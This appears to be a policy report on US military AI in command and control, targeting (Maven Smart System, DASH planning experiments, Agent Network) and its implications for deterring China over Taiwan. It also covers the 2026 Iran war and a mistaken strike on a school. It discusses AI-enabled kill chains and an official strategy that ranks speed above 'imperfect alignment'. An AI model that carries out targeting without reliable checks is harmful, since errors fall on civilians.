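# US military AI for command, targeting and missile defence, and what it means for deterrence between the United States and China

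## Deterrence between the United States and China, and when it fails

Deterrence is the effort to keep an adversary from acting by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. The United States mainly seeks to deter China from attacking Taiwan, the self-governing island of some 23 million people that Beijing claims as its territory. The US armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to systems for command, targeting and missile defence, and officials justify much of this work as a way to deter China. Whether it can do so depends first on what deterrence requires.

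### Denial, punishment and credibility

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, has described such a plan, which would use thousands of low-cost air and sea drones to help deter an attack on Taiwan (The Washington Times, 2026). Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening harm that outweighs its gains. One example is international economic sanctions, which the Stimson Center (2025) counts among the risks of an invasion for Beijing. Sanctions could make taking Taiwan too expensive to be worthwhile, although they would not physically stop an invasion. Nuclear retaliation is the most extreme form of punishment.

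A state practises extended deterrence when it threatens to fight for an ally or partner. This is harder than deterring an attack on itself, because the adversary may doubt that the state will accept heavy losses for somebody else's territory. The United States has defence treaties with Japan and the Philippines, but has had none with Taiwan since 1980.

Deterrence depends on credibility, which is how far the adversary believes that the other side can and will carry out its threat. Credibility requires capability and resolve, and Americans currently argue about both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) contends that the United States has run its weapons stocks so low that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It makes this judgement in support of a rebuilding programme, and planners in Beijing may assess American stocks differently. But the argument shows that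 even a technically superb force can lack credibility if it has too little ammunition.

### A war over Taiwan in outline

An invasion fleet would have to cross about 160 km of open sea (Army Recognition's figure) under satellite surveillance, then secure ports and landing zones under fire. The US Pacific command has its headquarters in Hawaii, roughly 8,000 km from Taiwan, so American forces would rely on closer bases, chiefly in Japan and on Guam. Those bases are within range of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Pentagon judges in its latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that PLA strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800–3,700 km) from the mainland.

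The Department of War sets out four courses that Beijing is likely considering against Taiwan. One is coercion short of full war, with cyberattacks and limited strikes meant to frighten Taipei into negotiating. Another is a campaign of missile and air strikes on bases, radars and leaders. China could also blockade the island's sea and air traffic for weeks or months, or it could land an army. A blockade would be slow and would leave Washington to decide whether to break it, perhaps by firing first. In a landing, the defence would have to sink ships faster than the PLA could put troops and supplies ashore. The Stimson Center considers such an operation more complex than the D-Day landings of 1944. The department regards it as enormously risky for China, but also as Beijing's most decisive option.

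Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act does not oblige it to use that capacity (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the resulting uncertainty is usually called "strategic ambiguity". A further provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §3357a*, writes denial into law by making it US policy to keep the capacity to resist a "fait accompli", in which China invades and seizes control of Taiwan before the United States can respond effectively. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy makes deterring a conflict over the island a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", meaning clear superiority.

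The political signals have been less steady. President Trump has not said whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing he seemed to depart from the Six Assurances, a set of 1982 promises about Taiwan. In June 2026 the diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that the assurances still stood but gave no timeline for an arms sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). The US ambassador to China, David Perdue, also had to explain after a Trump–Xi summit that Taiwan policy had not changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*. Brookings' *Repairing America’s signaling on Taiwan* calls for a consistent posture, which is a matter of resolve that better weapons or software would not address.

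Any such war would take place between two nuclear powers, with arsenals of very different size. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running table that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, give these estimates for 2026:

| Warheads | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, strategic (long-range) | 1,670 | 34 |
| Deployed, shorter-range | 100 | not applicable |
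| In reserve or storage | 1,930 | 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Total, with retired warheads | 5,042 | 620 |

The Department of War put the Chinese stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The two counts agree, but they are not fully independent. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the forces they can observe do not add up to the official figure unless they assign up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Some American officials expect faster growth. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as expecting the stockpile to at least triple by 2035. For deterrence, the total matters less than whether enough warheads would survive an American first strike to retaliate,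 which a count does not settle.

### The condition for deterrence

Deterrence holds when the attacker expects attacking to be worth less than waiting. If *p* is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, and *S*, *F* and *W* are the values of success, failure and waiting, this condition is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* < *W*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success (*S*) is worth 100 to Beijing, failure (*F*) −60 and waiting (*W*) 0. If Chinese leaders believe their chance of success (*p*) is 60%, attacking is worth 60 − 24 = +36, and they attack. At 30%, it is worth 30 − 42 = −12, and they wait. The break-even point is (*W* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*), here 60/160, or 37.5%. Denial means lowering *p* below that point.

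Now suppose that waiting is worth −20, because Beijing has come to think that Taiwan is drifting away for good. At a 30% chance of success, an attack is still worth −12, but that is now better than waiting. The threshold has dropped to 25%, and deterrence fails even though the military balance has not changed. The Department of War describes something close to this when it warns that a landing will probably look more appealing to Beijing as its other options narrow. Reassurance is therefore part of deterrence. When Washington repeats that it does not support any unilateral change to the status quo, it is trying to keep the value of waiting up. A military build-up can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it, because a new American capability that Beijing expects in five years may make waiting look worse now, well before it makes an attack harder.

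Punishment deters by lowering the payoffs from attacking. If waiting is again worth 0 and sanctions would lower Beijing's payoff by 30 whether it wins or loses, the threshold rises from 37.5% to about 56%. If Beijing sees only an even chance that the sanctions will come, they lower its expected payoff by 15, and the threshold rises only to about 47%.

Resolve matters for denial as well. If Beijing puts its chance of success at 80% without US intervention and 20% with it, even odds of intervention give an overall chance of 50%, well above the threshold of 37.5%. To be deterred, Beijing would have to think intervention more than about 71% likely. If better American technology cut the 20% to 10%, that figure would fall to about 61%. Even a perfect defence, which left China no chance against US intervention, would lower it only to about 53%. In this example, better capability can make up for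 some missing resolve, but far from all of it.

Every probability here is the attacker's belief, so a working weapon does not deter Beijing if Beijing doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it, and a weapon that Beijing overrates may deter very well. The public evidence on what Chinese leaders believe is thin and comes mostly from Washington. US intelligence agencies assessed in March 2026 that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and that its officials see a high risk of failure in a landing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). The Department of War likewise thinks that, as of 2024, Chinese officials remained unsure whether the PLA could take Taiwan while holding off the United States. If these assessments are right, Beijing's estimate of *p* is not high at present, but they provide less evidence about *W*.

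The condition also takes the attacker's estimate of the odds as given, though that estimate may be badly wrong. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, complained of false reports to its leadership, so the odds that reach Xi may differ from those his field commanders would give. The condition also treats China as a single decision-maker with one set of values. The Communist Party is highly sensitive to the charge that it is failing to defend Chinese interests, and a leader who expected to lose power by backing down might attack at odds that are terrible for the country. Finally, the condition assumes that someone weighs attacking against waiting, but some wars could begin without anyone doing so.

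### Crisis stability and the kinds of escalation

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks possible. Without it, each side's fear of being hit makes waiting less attractive to both. In the western Pacific, for example, American aircraft sit on bases that Chinese missiles can reach, and the launchers and radars those missiles depend on are exposed to American attack. Either side might save much of its force by shooting first, and each knows this about the other. Strategic stability is the broader term. The introduction to a 2026 roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to turn to nuclear weapons during a conflict.

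Escalation, a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, can be deliberate or inadvertent. Beijing would escalate deliberately if it ordered a landing after a blockade failed to make Taipei give in. Escalation is inadvertent when a country does not expect the other side to see its action as escalatory. For instance, US forces might destroy a unit of DF-26 missiles to protect their ships. The DF-26 can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Beijing could mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

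Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader ordered, such as a malfunction or a collision. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The two countries were at peace, and their governments settled the matter through diplomacy. The region is more crowded today. Rapp-Hooper (2026) told Congress that PLA ships and aircraft cross the median line of the Taiwan Strait, long treated as an informal boundary, almost every day. If the same collision happened during a blockade, the forces involved would already expect to fight.

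### Where AI comes in

"AI" in military writing covers at least three technologies that fail in different ways. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, for example to rank incoming missiles by time to impact. It is predictable but works poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee. Machine-learning models for images and signals learn from many labelled pictures or radar returns to identify objects such as ships or launchers in new ones, usually with a confidence score. They can search far more imagery than human analysts could, but they can make mistakes when camouflage, weather or a new type of vehicle makes a scene unlike their training data. Large language models learn from large amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and propose plans. Their typical failure is a fluent but false statement. A single military system may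 combine all three, so a claim that "AI" has sped something up is hard to assess without knowing which technology did which part.

The United States is applying AI to command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation and direct forces), to finding and selecting targets, and to missile and air defence. Much research on the consequences looks at the nuclear domain. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the dangers raised in such studies, including machine miscalculation, AI-induced accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. But AI could also affect deterrence well short of nuclear weapons. The first question is whether it lowers *p*, the likelihood that an attack on Taiwan would succeed. The second is whether Beijing believes threats that rest on AI. The third is whether better sensors,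 faster targeting and stronger missile defences would leave China confident that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, since a government that doubted this would have less reason to wait in a crisis. The fourth is whether faster machines, with their own kinds of error, make wars that nobody chooses more likely.

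## AI in command and control

A military command system has five jobs: building a picture of where friendly and enemy forces are, generating options, helping a commander choose, issuing orders and assessing the results. American staffs still do much of this by hand. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data from several screens and type it into another system. This is slow and leaves the data scattered, so AI tools cannot easily use it.

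### What AI adds at each step

If a Chinese troop transport left port during an invasion, a satellite, a drone and a listening post might each report it, at times a few minutes apart and positions several kilometres apart. Image-recognition models can label the ship, and other software estimates whether the three reports describe the same vessel. Mistakes at this stage are serious because every later step builds on them.

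The staff then needs options, which the military calls courses of action. One might send bombers from Guam with tankers and jamming aircraft, while another might use a submarine already nearby. Optimisation software can work out which combinations of aircraft, fuel and weapons are feasible. A language model can turn the commander's written intent into constraints for that software, or explain the resulting plans in prose.

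Software can also rank the plans, for example by expected losses or missiles used. But someone has to decide how many missiles a transport is worth, which depends on the rest of the war. Once the commander chooses a plan, AI can draft each unit's order in the right format. After the strike, image models can compare before-and-after pictures to estimate whether the ship is sinking or only smoking.

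In decision support, software helps a person make a choice. In a delegated decision, people set conditions in advance and the machine acts when it detects them. A warship's close-in gun works this way once its crew has switched it to fire automatically at incoming missiles. The Pentagon presents its new planning tools as decision support, but in practice the software can make part of the choice. If it shows a commander three plans out of several hundred, the commander is choosing only from those three. The Pentagon's requirements for future command systems, as GAO summarises them, include the ability to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses".

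### From CJADC2 to planning agents

Those requirements belong to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. CJADC2 is a concept that many separate programmes are supposed to follow. The Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025. It began in 2019 with the aim of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this aim as unrealistic. An October 2024 document instead lists 12 functions, from tracking targets to sharing data with allies.

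In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 (Demarest 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the department still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. Officials at several of the commands that would fight a war could not say how their projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO did find local successes. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, reported a tenfold rise in the targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours after it adopted tools from a series of data-sharing experiments. That figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

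Some of the obstacles have little to do with technology. Officials told GAO that the United States cannot put Japan and Australia on the same network unless those two countries have a data-sharing agreement with each other, even if both have one with the United States. Over-classification causes further delays. Both problems would matter in a war over Taiwan, which American forces would fight largely from Japanese bases. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the other, on a framework, arguing that an existing management process could serve that purpose. As of July 2026, GAO still listed all three as open.

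The Joint Fires Network is the part of CJADC2 most clearly meant for a war with China. It began in 2019 as an attempt to manage the many possible targets and weapons in such a war, a problem one official described to Breaking Defense as "who should shoot who?" The network puts targeting data into a common format and shows every service the same picture, which should help stop a ship and a bomber from firing at the same transport while another gets through. The US command in the Pacific developed it as an experiment, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls under-funded. In October 2025 an Air Force office took over the prototype to turn it into a regular programme that it can support and expand, according to the U.S. Air Force's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*.

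Planning agents are newer. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks and can use other software to do so. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). MeriTalk reports that the department describes the agents as human-supervised and that US Pacific Command is one of three commands taking part. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

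These projects are at very different stages. Forces already use Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting, and relied on it in the 2026 campaign against Iran (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The Joint Fires Network is moving from prototype to programme. The Army is still testing its own new system, Next Generation Command and Control. It scheduled a test with a whole division for July 2026, and the tentative goal for full implementation is fiscal 2032, according to Legis1. Agent Network has been launched, but no results have been published. A CJADC2 that connects all of these systems and includes allies is still only a plan.

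### The DASH experiments

The best public figures on AI planning come from three US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military staff working without them. The first, in April, reportedly made planning seven times faster, with machine errors "on par with human error", as its director told Breaking Defense. The later two produced more detailed figures:

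| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | Plan an operation across several domains, such as air, sea and space |
| Speed of the software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Speed of the staff | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Valid plans, software | "On par" with the staff | 97% for the best tool |
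| Valid plans, staff | No figure given | 48% |

The plan counts for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, says the machines took under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the human teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A planner who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to read one company's output. People can review only a small sample of that many plans, so other software has to discard most of them first, and its criteria determine much of the choice.

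Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, an error that is easy to miss without checking the forecast. This is compatible with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, since the staff made mistakes too. The department said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. That is encouraging for developers, but it also means that a small flaw in the code can make a fifth or more of the plans invalid.

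The figures for DASH 3 come from the Air Force's own article, by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force, alongside American, Canadian and British operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said the machines were "up to 90% faster". Taking one minute instead of 19 would save about 95% of the time, so the numbers are probably rounded or come from different problems. More importantly, the 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% is for typical human performance, and the article gives no average for the machines. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of their output "about 80% solutions".

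The Air Force also judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Henley does not identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. That knowledge could have biased them in either direction, and the Air Force has an interest in the success of a technology it is developing.

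The experiment put the human staff at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and most of the staff had trained for air operations, not for protecting a drifting warship or investigating a strange electronic signal. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software retained better than people did. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative sections so that its software could read them. Wartime data would rarely be so well prepared. The software also had to plan with unfamiliar material, and a war over Taiwan would present staffs with many problems outside their training. Even so, the experiment does not show that the software can beat an experienced joint staff working with its usual systems.

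DASH 3 also provides little evidence of whether developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH 2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. If the whole process took two hours and generating courses of action took 19 minutes, cutting that step to one minute would save 18 minutes, or 15% of the total. Saving more would require faster tools for the other steps. A two-week experiment in 2026 tried to connect several AI tools in one process, and Ohlund said it showed that they could work together to speed up attacks (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force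 in AI sprint*).

### The push to adopt AI, and the argument over testing

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven "pace-setting projects". Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. Ender's Foundry is to improve the simulations that help the US military stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but the memorandum does not explain what that means in practice.

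The strategy calls for the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, and lists testing and certification as possible "blockers". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The strategy justifies this speed by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment roughly means that a model does what its users intend.

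The strategy responds to real delays in adopting new software, which may need months of security checks before it can run on classified networks. By then, its developer may have released something much better. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such delays as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

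In June 2026 President Trump signed a broader order that also covers the intelligence agencies. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is therefore only partly right to interpret it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The testing deadline fell in early October, almost nine months after the January strategy directed the Pentagon to speed up.

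Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing has not kept pace with AI. A single round of tests could cover older military AI, which did one task and did not change, but today's models do many tasks and change constantly. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, and the DASH tools worked from data that people had checked, so these rates do not apply to military planning. The rates still support the point that a model's reliability has to be measured for the job it will do.

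In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If each company released a new model every three months, a new 30-day clock would start about every 11 days.

Their account of the presidential memorandum is less accurate. They write that it requires new models to be deployed within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The 30-day rule is in the January strategy, not the memorandum. The memorandum also names the officials who must produce the testing methods. They are right that it directs no money to the work.

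In August, Kane and Chaudhry also accused the Pentagon of missing its own deadline and making no statement about the status of the projects. The strategy had required first demonstrations by military users within six months, by 9 July 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* had announced one of the projects two weeks before the deadline, though launching a project does not show that it works. The strategy did not require the demonstrations to be public, so some may have taken place privately. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the accusation.

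### Does the faster side win?

The January strategy's claim that "speed wins" refers mainly to how fast the military adopts AI. The Air Force argues separately that in battle American forces, in Henley's words, "must make decisions faster than any adversary". A military could adopt AI quickly and still decide slowly, for instance if headquarters staff argued over every recommendation.

Faster decisions help against ships because ships move while the defender plans. A transport sailing at 15 knots covers almost 9 km in 19 minutes, the usual planning time for the staff in DASH 3, but only about half a kilometre in one minute. A defender who plans in one minute has more recent positions to aim at, and more chances to correct a miss in the roughly six hours the transport would take to cross the 160 km to Taiwan.

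However, if jamming delays the sensor report or the order by 18 minutes, the advantage is lost, which is why adversaries try to disrupt American command systems. GAO notes that full control of a contested battlespace would require links between hundreds of critical systems. According to HigherGov, the Joint Fires Network's objectives for fiscal 2026 include backup connections and a network that adapts when links are weak or cut. These are development goals and do not show how the network would perform under Chinese attack.

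Speed can also make bad information more damaging. If China sent decoys and the software mistook them for transports, a faster system would fire scarce missiles at them sooner and leave analysts less time to notice the mistake. But faster planning can also give commanders more time to question their options. A commander who must decide within 20 minutes and gets the options after one minute has 19 minutes left to question them. It is uncertain whether commanders would use the time that way, since the same tools could lead their superiors to expect an answer in two minutes.

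Vulnerable communications also affect who should decide. A shared picture of all targets and weapons favours centralised command, because one headquarters can then assign each missile where it is most useful. But if the links fail, that headquarters can no longer direct anyone. Even then, AI could help by giving a single ship's crew planning capacity that once required a large staff.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, compares centralised and decentralised command as one of its four competitions. It recommends using AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Under mission command, the decentralised option, a superior sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. RAND calls its assessment preliminary, and the recommendation does not contradict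 CJADC2, whose 12 functions include sending mission-command orders to lower commanders. The recommendation does suggest that the Pentagon should judge its planning tools partly by how well they work on a ship or at a remote base that has lost contact with headquarters.

Decentralisation has its own risks in a conflict with a nuclear power. A unit that has good software but is cut off from headquarters might plan a tactically sound attack on a battery of DF-26 missiles without knowing whether Washington would accept the risk of nuclear escalation. Before communications fail, senior commanders would have to decide which targets are off limits.

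## AI in finding and selecting targets

The DASH tools planned attacks on targets that had already been identified. To find and identify targets, the US military increasingly uses Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). "Maven" alone usually means the wider Pentagon programme, which also supplies image-recognition models to the platform.

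The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, after its drones had for years recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 when employees protested, and Palantir took over. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget and steadier funding. The system reportedly had some 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

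### One target, from sensor to strike

If a drone films a mobile missile launcher, the Maven Smart System puts the video on one map with other feeds, which can include satellite radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Analysts once collected this material from separate systems, sometimes as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says they spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.

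A computer-vision model scans the video for objects that resemble the launchers in its training pictures. When it finds a likely match, a yellow box appears around the object on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label, ideally after checking a second source, such as a radar image of the same spot.

Before the correctly labelled launcher becomes a target, staff still have to determine its exact position, decide whether they may lawfully attack it and weigh it against other targets. The platform can help by showing friendly forces and civilians nearby, if its data on them is up to date.

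An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or missile units that could make the attack, and the operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request goes up the chain of command, and if a commander approves it, the order reaches the firing unit through the same platform. The U.S. Department of War reports that in a recent exercise, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through Maven while practising how to load its launcher onto a transport aircraft. After a strike, analysts judge from new images whether the target was destroyed and store their assessment in the platform. If the target survived, they can put it back on the list.

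Much of the time saved comes between human decisions, because staff no longer have to copy detections from one system into the next. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. As with the planning tools, staff can spend the saved time on checking or on doing more work.

### What language models add

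Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can process thousands of these detections and identify patterns over time. An analyst might ask in plain English where one type of launcher has tended to stop over the past month. Batir said the models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Another tool searches the rules on what the United States may disclose to foreign governments and sends releasable intelligence to partners' networks. That could give Japanese forces target information sooner, but it cannot replace the data-sharing agreements that GAO found missing.

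An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster than it was without either technology. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only speed.

Language models can also add errors of their own. If the vision model has mislabelled several lorries as missile launchers, a language model may report that a launcher unit has moved into the area. That sentence reads like a finding, and a commander who sees nothing else cannot tell how weak the detections were.

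The platform's first language models came from Anthropic, whose Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In late February 2026, just before the war with Iran began, the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to press reports cited by CSIS, the military still used Claude through Maven during the war. Palantir says its software can work with many models. But a new model may produce different output from the same detections, so results obtained with one model do not automatically hold for its successor.

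### How fast Maven works

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with software companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole process, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in US military history.

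Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The study leaves out operational details because the military still uses the system, and it does not explain how anyone measured "performance". It also compares an exercise with a war in which the enemy hid and shot back. Still, the result supports the claim that Maven greatly reduces the staff needed to process a target. That would be valuable in the Pacific, where a ship or small island base has room for 20 targeting staff but not 2,000.

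Army leaders hope such a cell will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The numbers were much larger in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same figure for the joint American and Israeli attack, so the figure may include Israeli strikes. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets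 within 96 hours. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* quotes a White House total of 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

If 1,000 of those strikes came on the first day, the other 37 days averaged about 324 a day. Preparation probably explains much of the difference, because the United States and its ally chose when to start the war and their staffs could assemble the first day's target list in advance. The later rate is a better guide to what the United States can sustain, though it depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles as much as on software.

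These figures do not show how many targets were what the military believed them to be, or how many the strikes destroyed. They also do not separate the targets that Maven found from those already in the files, so a headquarters analysts had known about for ten years counts the same as a launcher that a vision model spotted that morning. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 mistaken strikes.

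Striking many targets does not guarantee military success either. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The criticism applies less well to Taiwan, where sinking enough transport ships would defeat a landing. But the result would still depend on hitting the right few hundred ships, and several thousand strikes on other targets would not make up for missing them.

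### Wrong strikes and AI's part in them

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, according to an Associated Press investigation. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

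*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises the most detailed account of the US strike on an Iranian girls' school, which three people gave to CNN. The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard. Senior Pentagon officials were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated the database entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some of them ten years old. Two target databases contained warnings that the information needed updating before use, but commanders went ahead anyway.

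Experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is compatible with CNN's account, because a missile can accurately hit coordinates that should have been deleted years earlier. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects the report.

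How much AI contributed is unclear. O'Connor notes that several media reports, citing American officials, blame over-reliance on AI along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. But no official finding identifies a tool that selected the school or misread an image of it. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a correct warning from the databases, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a machine too much. AI may still have contributed indirectly, by letting the military process so many targets that checking each one became impractical. Image-recognition software might have prevented the strike, since it is good at comparing old and new satellite pictures. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such protective features and so don't get them.

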